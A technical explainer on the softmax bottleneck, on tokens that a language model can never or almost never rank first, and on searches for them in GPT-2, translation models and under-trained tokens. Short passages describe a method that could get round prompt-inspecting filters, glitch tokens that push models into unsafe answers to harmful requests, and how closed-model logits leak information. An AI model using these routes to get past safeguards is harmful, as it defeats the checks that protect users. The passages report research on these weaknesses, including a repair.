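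Real models are far wider than this. With 5,120 dimensions and 248,320 tokens, a random row could be shortened to about 7% of the typical length and its token would still rank first when the hidden state points in the row's direction. But trained rows are not random. Training can push many rows towards the same region, and a token that hardly appears in the training text may have a row close to the average of the others. Width alone is therefore no reason to expect never-first tokens in a modern model, but this estimate doesn't rule them out in any particular model.

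### How many tokens can share the top

Sampling depends on more than the top-ranked token. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to the top m tokens at once, for "rather large values of m". Their tests on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive upper limits on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify.

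The post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes the idea of the proof, which starts with m tokens picked at random from a vocabulary whose rows are random. Exactly one weighted sum of those m rows (the weights may be negative) gives all m tokens the same chosen logit. If that vector is the hidden state, every other token has a lower logit with high probability. Lengthening the hidden state widens the gap, so each of the m tokens can have a probability as close to 1/m as we like. The post adds that the proof makes some simplifying assumptions.

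A rough calculation shows how large m can be. If the entries have a standard deviation of 1 and each chosen token has a logit of 1, the squared length of this hidden state is about m/(d − m). The other rows played no part in choosing it, so their logits behave like random draws around zero. The largest is about √(2 ln V) times the hidden state's length. The chosen tokens lead when that product is below 1, which gives

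m < d / (1 + 2 ln V).

For m = 1, this is nearly the same threshold as before. The m tokens don't need equal probabilities. Small adjustments to the hidden state can set the differences between their logits, while a large enough norm keeps the other tokens' logits far lower.

This is an estimate for a typical group of m tokens. Demanding that every possible group can lead is much harder, but a carefully designed matrix can do it for surprisingly large groups. Give token number t the row (t, t², t³, t⁴). To put tokens 3 and 7 in the lead, use the hidden state (420, −142, 20, −1), which gives token t a logit of

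441 − (t − 3)² × (t − 7)².

Tokens 3 and 7 both have a logit of 441, and every other token has a lower one. The same construction works for any pair, so four dimensions are enough for any two tokens to tie for first, however large the vocabulary. With 2m dimensions, any m tokens can tie for first. The numbers soon become too large for a computer to handle accurately, so the construction shows what is geometrically possible but isn't practical for a real model.

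When d is even and the vocabulary is much larger than d, no output matrix of width d can let every set of d/2 + 1 tokens fill the top ranks. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 rows of the matrix can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, so the tokens in one group can't all outrank those in the other. The smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 tokens.

| Size of output layer | Typical group, random rows | Every group, best possible rows |
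|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 34 | 384 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | about 198 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | about 317 | 4,096 |

Qwen recommends sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens. For random rows of the size that Qwen3.8-27B uses, a typical group of 20 is well within the limit. But a group of words with related meanings is not typical, because such words are the most likely to satisfy equations like the one linking "boy", "girl", "king" and "queen". They also tend to be candidates for the same place in a sentence.

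The network also has to find the right hidden state. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* expresses doubt that trained networks compute the hidden state used in the proof, since this requires inverting a different matrix for every group of tokens. To explore an alternative, the paper trains a small network to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. The network learned something like a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores each item by marking a few positions in a list and recognises an item when all its positions are marked. The requested tokens received nearly all the probability. Occasionally, an unrequested token's positions were all marked by chance, and that token joined the top group. The paper has no evidence that large language models work this way, but the experiment makes it more plausible that a network can learn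 to use a narrow output layer well.

### Whether language needs more dimensions

The bottleneck reduces accuracy only if the true table L has a high rank. Yang and colleagues supposed that it does, because the likely next words depend so much on context. For example, "Korea" often follows "North" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They acknowledged that this would be hard to prove, since nobody has the true distribution of a language.

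*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Izzo counted how often each token followed each of about 84,000 strings from that data, then fitted a table of logits with rank 2,560 to the resulting distributions, without a neural network. The table fit them much more closely than even the largest fully trained Pythia models did. At least on these strings, the output layer's rank explains little of the gap between the models' predictions and the data.

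Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis does not hold for this sample. This does not refute the hypothesis, because Yang and colleagues' theorem is about an exact match, and a high-rank table can have a close low-rank approximation. The sample probably also makes a good fit easier, because many longer strings in a training set have only one or a few continuations. A narrow output layer can easily represent a distribution concentrated on so few tokens, as the circle shows for a single token. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would stay good with many more strings, noting that Pythia made about 300 billion predictions in training.

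### Longer continuations

These limits all apply to one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar structure in longer texts. They built tables with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. Each entry is the token's logit after that beginning and continuation, shifted so that the logits at each step average zero. The tables had up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, and mostly included only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each continuation.

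For a wide range of models, tables of much lower rank closely approximated these tables. The error fell as a power law as the permitted rank rose, and the pattern stayed similar for larger tables. Untrained models lacked this structure, which appeared early in training.

The low rank must come from what the layers below the output layer have learned, because the softmax bottleneck does not explain it. The bottleneck limits the rank of the columns for one continuation to d. But each further continuation leads to new hidden states and can add up to d to the limit, so a few continuations are enough to raise it above the number of rows.

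Golowich and colleagues used this approximate low-rank structure to generate text. They approximated the row for one prompt by a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, then produced a coherent continuation of the original prompt by querying the model only on those other prompts. They warn that the method could get around filters that inspect prompts. Their *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) takes approximately low rank as a simplified description of a language model and studies what someone can learn about the model from it.

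An approximate relation between logits does not by itself rule out a text. If D's logit in the four-token example only approximately equalled the weighted average of the others, D could overtake them wherever the error exceeded the gap between that average and the highest of the other logits. The structure measured in longer texts is approximate, so it makes a model's behaviour more predictable without making any continuation impossible.

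## Searches for such tokens in real models

To find out whether a model has tokens it can never rank first, researchers test its output matrix one token at a time. They need only the matrix and any biases.

### Looking for a winning hidden state

Token i ranks first when its lead over every other token j, (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ), is greater than zero. These inequalities are linear in the hidden state h, so standard software can search for an h that satisfies all of them by solving a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to linear inequalities. For one token of Qwen3.8-27B, the program would have 5,120 unknowns and 248,319 inequalities. The solver can't get stuck at a merely local optimum, so a correctly written program that runs to completion finds a solution if there is one, apart from rounding errors.

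Solvers cannot handle a strict "greater than", so the program needs some way to measure how clearly the token wins. Grivas and colleagues measure it by the largest ball that fits inside the token's winning region. The distance from h to the boundary where tokens i and j tie is token i's lead over j divided by |wᵢ − wⱼ|. The program is therefore:

maximise r

subject to (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) ≥ r × |wᵢ − wⱼ| for every j ≠ i,

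with every entry of h between −100 and 100.

The solution h is the centre of the ball, known as the Chebyshev centre, and r is the radius. If r is positive, h ranks the token first, and so does every other vector less than r away from it. The limits of ±100 are there because, without a bias, a winning region is an infinite cone, which has room for balls of any size.

In the four-token example with A = (4, 0), B = (−2, 3), C = (−2, −3) and D = (1, 0), the program gives A a radius of 89.4, with the centre at (100, 0). That radius depends on the limits, and limits of ±1 would reduce it to 0.894. The meaningful measure is the ratio of the radius to the length of h, which is 0.894, the sine of half the angle of A's wedge. No positive radius is possible for D. If D has a bias of 1.5, its winning region is a closed triangle, and the largest ball in it has a radius of 0.41 and its centre at (0.09,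 0). The triangle's size does not depend on the limits, so this radius measures how precisely the network would have to place h.

### The fast search

Solving a linear program for every token takes too long, so Grivas and colleagues first run a cheaper search. It starts with the hidden state equal to the token's own row. If some other token k ranks first there, the search reflects the hidden state across the boundary where i and k tie, as if in a mirror:

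h′ = h − 2 × [(wᵢ − wₖ) · h + (bᵢ − bₖ)] / |wᵢ − wₖ|² × (wᵢ − wₖ)

Token i now leads token k by as much as it trailed before. The search repeats this step until token i ranks first or the search reaches 2,500 steps. Each reflection brings the hidden state closer to every point in token i's winning region, because the whole region lies on the far side of the mirror. A step takes little more compute than calculating the logits once.

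Suppose the rows are A = (9, 0), B = (3, 3), C = (3, −3) and E = (1, 0), and we are testing whether E can rank first. At E's own row, (1, 0), the logits are 9 for A, 3 for B and C, and 1 for E. Reflecting across the boundary between E and A gives (−1, 0), where the logits are −9 for A, −3 for B and C, and −1 for E, so E ranks first after one reflection.

The same search for D in the earlier example never ends. It starts at (1, 0), where A ranks first, and moves to (−1, 0), where B and C tie for first. If it picks B, it moves to (0, −1), where C ranks first, and the next reflection returns it to (1, 0).

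### What a result proves

| Result | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Either method finds a winning hidden state | The token can rank first for at least one vector |
| The linear program has no solution, and there is no bias | The token can never rank first |
| The linear program has no solution, and there is a bias | The token cannot rank first within the limits on h, but may do so beyond them |
| The fast search runs out of steps | Nothing |

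If a search finds a hidden state that ranks the token first, computing the logits confirms it. Without a bias, a negative result is just as easy to check. The token's row is then a weighted average of other rows, and the weights prove that no hidden state can rank the token first. Neither result shows which hidden states the network can produce from a text.

Failing to find a direction that ranks a token first is weak evidence that none exists, as an experiment with the open model GPT-J illustrates. The post *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* describes drawing 3 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and recording which token ranked first for each. It assumes that GPT-J scores tokens with its token embeddings, as the original GPT did. Of 50,257 tokens, 510 never ranked first, including 85 of 133 tokens already known to cause odd behaviour. When random embeddings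 replaced the trained ones, every token ranked first at least 16 times.

The 510 tokens also include 72 of the first 93 in the vocabulary, which are single digits, letters and punctuation marks. If all 72 were never-first tokens, greedy decoding could not emit most of the characters on a keyboard, which is implausible for a working model. With so many dimensions, random directions are a poor way to find the regions where a token ranks first. Even a token that ranks first everywhere within 45 degrees of some direction would rank first in fewer than one draw in 10⁶⁰⁰. The author treats the result as evidence, not proof, that the odd tokens lie inside the hull.

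### Small models in 2020

Demeter and colleagues were the first to search language models for such tokens. They trained two kinds of model on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words. One was AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, and the other was Yang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes. They trained each kind with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions.

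The standard program for computing convex hulls was too slow above ten dimensions, so the search used a new approximate detector. Ignoring biases, a word x gets a higher logit than a word p for every hidden state within 90 degrees of the direction from p to x. To test p, the detector uses a grid of angles to rule out a slightly narrower range around the direction from p to each other word. If no directions remain, it classifies p as an interior word, meaning one inside the hull.

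To measure the effect, the researchers found the highest probability that each word reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. They compared the results with those of a trigram model, which predicts a word from counts of which words followed the previous two. A trigram model has no output vectors, so none of its words can be inside a hull.

| Model | d | Words classed as interior | Interior words, model | Interior words, trigrams | Other words, model |
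|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 20.7% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 15.6% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 12.5% | 99.0% |
| Mixture | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 16.8% | 76.5% |
| Mixture | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 92.9% |
| Mixture | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 30.9% | 97.3% |

AWD-LSTM always gave interior words much lower probabilities than trigram counts did. In the mixture, this gap shrank as the width grew, and at 200 dimensions the mixture's probabilities for these words were higher than the trigram counts gave.

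The effect on overall accuracy was small. Demeter and colleagues blended trigram predictions into the 100-dimensional mixture in contexts likely to lead to an interior word. This reduced the perplexity of interior words in the test text from 645.6 to 306.7, but perplexity over the whole test text fell only from 67.4 to 67.0.

The counts of interior words are much less certain than the probabilities. On the first ten dimensions of one model, where an exact answer was available, nearly all the words that the detector classed as interior were interior, but it found only 68% of the interior words, which would make the counts too low. However, a vocabulary of this size has many interior words in ten dimensions, so a detector can easily be right about them there and still be wrong in 200 dimensions.

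The researchers also chose the range of excluded directions for each model so that the detector would class at least 1,000 words as interior, which made a result of zero unlikely from the start. They acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how well the detector performed on the full models.

The 40% figure suggests that the test used to place these words inside the hull performed badly at 200 dimensions. A word inside the hull always has a rival that is at least as probable, even in a mixture of softmaxes, so its probability can't exceed 50%. For 500 such words to average 40%, at least half of them would have to reach 30% or more. Unless the biases are large, a word can reach 30% only if its row is close to one other row or to a blend of very few, which is unlikely for so many words in 200 dimensions. Many of the words were probably outside the hull. This is an inference from the published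 averages, and an exact test of the same matrices would show whether it is right.

### One hundred and fifty models in 2022

Grivas and colleagues ran their two-stage test on 150 published models, of which 7 were language models and 143 were translation models. This took three days on a 12-core desktop processor.

None of the seven language models had a token that could never rank first. Six were models that fill in missing words (two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa), and the seventh was the smallest GPT-2, which writes text from left to right. In all seven, the fast search found a hidden state that ranked each token first, taking fewer than 1.2 steps on average, so the linear program was not needed.

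The translation models came from four groups:

| Source | Models | Width d | Output bias | Models with affected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki NLP | 32 | 512 | Yes | 13 |
| Facebook AI Research (FAIR) | 4 | 1,024 | No | 0 |
| University of Edinburgh | 82 | 500 or 512 | Yes | 0 |
| Bergamot project | 25 | 256 to 1,024 | Yes | 0 |

For the Helsinki models, the researchers tested only tokens in the language that the model translates into. They chose language pairs with different scripts so they could tell the two languages' tokens apart, and they skipped tokens with digits or punctuation. The number of affected tokens per model ranged from 1 (Spanish to Arabic) to 184 (Arabic to English). The 13 counts add up to 584, but some tokens were counted in more than one model. The paper gives the number of different tokens as 427 in one place and 476 in another.

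Of these, 307 were single characters. Most of the others were fragments of garbled text, along with the marker for unknown text. Only two were recognisable word stems: "erecti", in the Bulgarian-to-English model, and "Предварительны", the Russian word for "preliminary" missing its last letter, in the English-to-Russian model. Both exist because the tokeniser splits rare spellings in odd ways. For example, "erecti" came from misspellings and unusual word forms in clinical texts. The researchers expect little effect on translations because the models can write the same words with other tokens.

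All 13 affected models have an output bias, but 126 translation models without affected tokens have one too. A bias is therefore not enough to cause the problem. Among the translation models, only the four from FAIR lack a bias, which is too few to show whether omitting it prevents the problem. The groups also differ in architecture, training data and width, which Grivas and colleagues say makes it hard to identify a cause. The clearest pattern is that the affected tokens are rare.

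The bias also makes the limits on the hidden state matter, and some of the 584 cases may depend on them. In the Russian-to-English model, the fast search failed on 90 tokens, yet the final count of affected tokens is 159. The procedure also sends a token to the linear program if the fast search finds a winning hidden state outside the limits. The most likely explanation is therefore that at least 69 of the 159 tokens can rank first, but only when some entry of the hidden state is beyond ±100. By the same reasoning, this applies to at least 144 tokens in the Arabic-to-English model and 9 in the French-to-Russian one, which would bring the total to at least 222 of the 584 cases. These tokens would not strictly count as never-first tokens, but greedy decoding would still never emit them if the network's hidden states stay within the limits.

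The researchers checked that assumption by running 10 million sentence pairs through two of the affected models. The entries of the hidden state stayed between −57.5 and 58.9 in the Bulgarian-to-English model and between −95.4 and 94.4 in the English-to-Russian one. Both ranges were within the limits, though the second was only narrowly so. Neither model is among the three whose counts seem to depend on the limits.

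Training the same model again can change how hard its tokens are to test. Three of Edinburgh's Chinese-to-English models differ only in the random seed that set their starting weights. The fast search failed on 8 tokens in one, 3 in another and 366 in the third, though the linear program showed that all of them can rank first. Narrower models were not always harder to test. Bergamot's small "student" models, trained to imitate larger "teachers", were easier to test than the teachers, although some had only a quarter of the width.

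The results apply to greedy decoding. Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities, so it can keep a token that ranks second. Grivas and colleagues leave open how beam search affects tokens that can never rank first. Their models are also much narrower than current ones, with at most 1,024 dimensions.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) examines a method that improves a model's predictions by looking up similar contexts in a store of training text and seeing which token came next. The store can give any token the highest probability, so one possible explanation for the improvement was that it helped tokens trapped inside the hull. The paper rejected this explanation because no row was inside the hull in either its own model, with a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, or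 the method's original model, with about 260,000.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In 2023, a post on an online forum for AI alignment research reported that GPT-2 did have tokens that could never rank first, which it called "unspeakable". The author first set the hidden state equal to each token's own row, as the fast search does. In GPT-2 small, 14 printable tokens and several dozen unprintable ones lost to another token in this test. A linear program then seemed to show that 11 of the 14 printable tokens could not rank first for any hidden state. One was " externalTo" (the leading space is part of the token), which lost very narrowly to " exting".

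In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, 33 printable tokens did not score highest at their own rows, and the program classed 4 of them as unspeakable. The author then realised that the program had left out the bias. With it included, all 33 failed.

The author later added a notice at the top of the post that a reader had found a serious bug, and that there were probably fewer unspeakable tokens than originally reported and more that were merely hard to produce. Neither the notice nor the comments describe the bug.

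The published code has at least one error that would have this effect. This is an inference from the code, and the notice may refer to a different error. The program requires every token's logit, including the tested token's own, to be lower than the tested token's logit by a small margin. No number is lower than itself, so the program has no solution for any token, including common ones such as " the".

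Rounding hid the problem because solvers treat a condition as met if it is violated by a tiny amount. The solver function used here, SciPy's *linprog(method='highs')*, has a documented default tolerance of 0.0000001. The author found a solution with a margin of 0.0000001 but none with 0.000000101. The result changes exactly where the violation of the impossible condition exceeds the tolerance, so the change is not evidence about the token.

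With the smaller margin, the solver did return a hidden state, and the author checked whether the token ranked first there. This check can also fail for a token that can rank first, because the program maximises the token's own logit instead of its lead. For example, let E = (1, 0) again, with A = (9, 0), B = (3, 3) and C = (3, −3). E leads by 2 at the hidden state (−1, 0), but its logit there is −1. Within the region where E wins, its logit is highest right next to (0, 0), where all four tokens almost tie. A program that maximises E's logit therefore returns a hidden state at which E barely wins. Most neural network software defaults to a number format in which logits around 10 are accurate only to about 0.000001, ten times the margin, so rounding could put another token first.

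The two studies also made different assumptions:

| | Grivas and colleagues | The 2023 post |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 versions with reported results | Small | Small and XL |
| Bias | None | None at first, then added |
| Limits on each entry | ±100 | ±1 |
| Sign of success | A hidden state that puts the token first | The same, after maximising the token's logit with a margin of 0.0000001 |

Without a bias, the different limits hardly matter, because a hidden state that ranks a token first still does so when multiplied by 100. They could matter only for a token whose lead is smaller than the margin.

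The post's limits matter a great deal when there is a bias. GPT-2's output layer has no bias of its own, so the bias in the post must come from the final LayerNorm, whose weights and shift the author's software folds into the output layer. The limits then apply to the vector just before the weights and shift. LayerNorm scales this vector so that its squared entries average 1, which puts at least one entry outside the limits unless every entry is exactly 1 or −1. The limits therefore exclude practically every vector that GPT-2 can produce. This may be why all 33 tokens failed once the author added the bias.

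For GPT-2 small, the 2022 result is the stronger evidence because the fast search found, for every token, a hidden state that ranks it first, and this result does not depend on a linear program or its tolerances. The two findings about " externalTo" are compatible if the token can rank first but the post's program could not show it, though this explanation is an inference. The question remains unsettled for GPT-2 XL, which the 2022 study did not test and for which the post's results are unreliable. It also remains open whether LayerNorm lets GPT-2 small produce the hidden states that the search found.

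### Testing a model from its outputs

All these searches used models whose output matrix is public. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that a customer who can obtain complete sets of output probabilities from a closed model can run the same test without the matrix.

The reason is that the hull condition survives a change of coordinates. Suppose we collect the logits of the whole vocabulary for d different prompts. Each token now has a list of d logits, one per prompt, which we can treat as its new row:

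ℓᵢ = wᵢH,

where the columns of H are the d unknown hidden states. If no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, H is invertible. Then wᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼ wⱼ holds exactly when ℓᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼ ℓⱼ, with the same weights. A token is inside the hull of the hidden rows exactly when it is inside the hull of the observed ones.

Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because converting one to the other shifts all the observed rows by the same amount. If the output layer has a bias, one extra prompt is enough to handle it. Subtracting its logits from those of the other prompts cancels the biases, and the test then uses the extra prompt's logits in place of the biases.

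Companies rarely return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but some interfaces return the few most probable tokens and let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. Customers can then push a few tokens at a time to the top, read their probabilities and calculate what they would have been without the change. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, similar to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost between $410 and $2,724. The higher figure allows for an interface that gives slightly different answers to the same query, as OpenAI's did. A company can block the method by not letting customers adjust logits, and the researchers knew of no way around that.

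A customer can't learn the lengths of the hidden states from the observed rows, and so can't apply limits such as ±100 or work out the true size of a winning region. Small errors in the probabilities could also move a row from inside the hull to outside it, or the reverse. Finlayson and colleagues left the search to future work.

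## Tokens that could rank first but almost never do

A token can pass the hull test and still almost never appear in a model's output, because the hidden states that the trained network computes from text hardly ever fall inside the token's winning region. Such a token is suppressed rather than excluded, because its probability is tiny in practice but it could still rank first.

Most known examples are under-trained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. They exist because developers usually build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller collection of text. A username that recurs in that collection can get its own token but hardly appear in the text used to train the model.

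Being under-trained is easy to confuse with two other properties:

| Property | What determines it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Never first | The rows of the unembedding matrix, and any biases | Solve a linear program |
| Under-trained | How often the token occurs in the training text | Count it, or infer the count from the model's weights |
| Never produced by the tokeniser | The rules for cutting text into tokens | Turn the token into text and tokenise that text again |

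A token can have one of these properties without the others. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that the open model OLMo has more than 200 tokens made of spaces and line breaks that the tokeniser never produces, yet many of them seem to have occurred in training. The tokeniser's rules restrict only the input, so a model can still emit a token that no user can type.

### Why unseen tokens crowd together

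At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, called the target. If the target is token t and there is no bias, the loss is

ℓ = −ln pₜ = −wₜ · h + ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h).

Differentiating with respect to the row of token i gives (pᵢ − 1)h if i is the target and pᵢh if it isn't. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, with a step size η:

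If i is the target: wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(1 − pᵢ)h

If i is not the target: wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηpᵢh

The target's row moves towards the hidden state, and every other row moves away from it in proportion to its token's probability. The row of a token that is never the target therefore only moves away from hidden states.

Early in training, every token has a probability of about 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. All unseen tokens therefore get nearly the same push, in the direction opposite to the average hidden state. If their probabilities later differ, the more probable of two unseen tokens is pushed harder, which narrows the gap. The push also weakens as a token's probability falls.

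This evens out the rows only in the directions of the model's hidden states. In other directions, the random starting values remain unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step.

With weight decay, the crowding would end with all unseen tokens having identical rows. If we hold the hidden states fixed and add a penalty on the squared length of each row, the loss is strictly convex in the rows and has a single minimum. Swapping the rows of two unseen tokens doesn't change the loss, so those rows must be identical at the minimum. Tokens with identical rows and no bias can tie for first, but none can rank first alone. This process would therefore eventually turn any group of two or more unseen tokens into never-first tokens, though real training may stop well before that.

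### Representation degeneration

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) described this mechanism in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, after training a Transformer to translate English into German. The token vectors lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity, meaning the angle between them was less than 90 degrees. Their explanation was that most words are rare, so training pushes the vectors for those words away from most hidden states.

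Gao and colleagues consider a word that never occurs in training and hold everything else fixed. They prove that the loss keeps falling as the word's row moves to infinity if some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. (The test for never-first tokens uses the hull of the rows instead.) They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best row for a sufficiently rare word is close to the best row for an unseen one.

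LayerNorm makes such a direction almost certain to exist. Before the learned weights γ and the shift δ, the entries of a normalised vector sum to zero. Every hidden state therefore satisfies

Σₖ hₖ/γₖ = Σₖ δₖ/γₖ,

and the right-hand side is the same for every input. Unless it is exactly zero, either the vector with entries 1/γₖ or its negative has the same negative dot product with every hidden state the model can produce.

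RMSNorm does not subtract the mean or add a shift, so this argument does not apply to models that use it, such as Qwen3. If the hidden states surround the origin, an unseen row stops at a finite distance even without weight decay.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested which part of the gradient makes a model predict rare tokens poorly. They trained a six-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and classed the least frequent 20% of tokens as rare. One part of the gradient pulls a rare token's row towards hidden states where that token is the target. A second part pushes the row away from hidden states where the target is a common token, and a third pushes it away from those where the target is another rare token. The push from common targets was the main cause of the poor predictions. The perplexity of rare tokens was almost ten times as high with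 that push active as with it blocked.

Yu and colleagues then weakened the harmful pushes on each rare token according to its rarity. The perplexity of rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while perplexity over the whole test text stayed at 15.5. The number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human comparison text. Either the ordinary model could already produce many of these tokens, or a modest change to training made that possible. We can't tell which, because the experiment did not include a hull test.

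A narrow cone does not by itself mean that any token is inside the hull, because adding the same long vector to every row makes all the cosine similarities positive but changes no probabilities. This may be one reason attempts to widen the cone have had mixed results. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) lists studies in which reducing degeneration improved performance and others in which it had no effect or did harm.

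### Inside the hull or beyond it

The push can leave an unseen token inside the hull or move it out through the far side. Suppose four ordinary tokens have the rows (3, 2), (3, −2), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and every hidden state in training has a positive first coordinate. An unseen token U starts near (0, 0), and training pushes it to the left.

When U is at (−0.5, 0), it is inside the hull and can never rank first. When U is at (−2, 0), it is outside the hull, past the left edge, and ranks first at the hidden state (−1, 0), where its logit is 2 and the next highest is 1. But at every hidden state with a positive first coordinate, U's logit is negative and at least one of the first two tokens has a positive logit, so U cannot rank first. Someone watching this model's output therefore could not tell whether U is at (−0.5, 0) or (−2, 0).

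When there are several unseen tokens, some can fall inside the hull. If three of them end up at (−2, 0.1), (−2, −0.1) and (−1.9, 0), the third is inside because the other two lie farther out on either side of it. In thousands of dimensions, random differences between the rows make this much less likely.

Both outcomes seem to occur in real models. Every token of GPT-2 small passed Grivas and colleagues' test, so any under-trained tokens in that model are outside the hull. Some rare tokens in the Helsinki translation models failed it, at least for hidden states within the test's limits.

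Land and Bartolo suggest that models learn a direction shared by the rows of unused tokens and use it to give all of them strongly negative logits at once. This is consistent with those rows clustering on the far side of the hull, but Land and Bartolo present their explanation as a working hypothesis and did not run a hull test on the tokens they found.

### Finding under-trained tokens

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described the first widely discussed cases, a set of tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave erratically. With many of these tokens, GPT-3 gave different outputs to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, which should always select the top-ranked token. This was possibly because the top tokens were nearly tied, in which case tiny rounding differences between runs can change which one ranks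 first. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the tokens still caused erratic behavior in the older models.

Land and Bartolo turned the search into a mostly automatic procedure and applied it to 24 open-weight models:

1. Turn each token into text and tokenise it again, setting aside tokens that don't come back as themselves and those that contain only part of a character.
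2. Rank the rest by how under-trained they look. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, use the length of the token's row in the embedding matrix. An input row gets no gradient when its token is absent, so weight decay shrinks it towards zero. If the model uses one matrix for both, measure how closely the row's direction matches that of tokens known to be unused.
3. Take the top 2% and prompt the model to repeat each token. Confirm the token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

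Because OLMo's training data is public, this ranking could be compared with how often each token occurred in training, and the two matched closely. Land and Bartolo also ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens. They found that 191 met the criterion, and 175 of those were in the top 2% of the ranking.

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, but the share varied widely:

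| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 | 0.36% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were trained on the same dataset. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokeniser with different training data and had 20 times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-NeoX. One of them was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed in either version of GPT-2 tested. For Qwen1.5, 83% of the candidates met the criterion, so the 2% cutoff probably missed many more.

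*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two later methods that look for other signs. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of token vectors. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, so it doesn't depend on a known pattern in the vectors.

### Current models

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports that such tokens still occur in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also asked ten open-weight models, using greedy decoding, to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens (6.8%), Gemma-4-31B failed on 8.3% and Llama-3.1-70B on 7.8%.

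These shares are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's. The new test covers the whole vocabulary, including fragments of characters, and counts any answer that isn't an exact copy as a failure. It also checks only the text of the answer, so a model can pass by spelling the string with other tokens, without ever ranking the token itself first.

A failure to repeat a token is no better as evidence about the output layer. Tang and colleagues repaired such failures by replacing the problem token in the prompt with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model's weights. This worked for about 85% of the tokens that Qwen3.8-27B had failed to repeat. In those cases, the model could write the string but had trouble reading the token.

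A model's trouble reading tokens it almost never writes can also affect safety. When the researchers inserted such tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of the requests, and the repair lowered this to 6.1%.

### Learning to aim at a token

A token's row is only half of the matter, because the layers below must also learn to produce hidden states in its winning region. Differentiating the loss with respect to the hidden state shows how they learn this. Gradient descent tries to move h in the direction

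wₜ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ,

towards the target's row and away from the average row, weighted by the current probabilities. If two rare tokens have nearly the same row, they give the network nearly the same feedback. It can learn to aim at the crowd without learning to pick out either token.

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer impairs this feedback for all tokens. They tested the idea with a toy language in which each text is one randomly chosen token, repeated, so the model only had to copy the previous token. The model had 576 dimensions, and the vocabulary ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens.

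With 16,384 tokens, a sample from the model repeated its starting token correctly. With 32,768, the sample contained some errors, and with 131,072, the model lost the starting token almost immediately. At the largest sizes, none of the learning rates tested worked within the 5,000 training steps. Solutions do exist, however, because even random rows in 576 dimensions would almost certainly let every token rank first.

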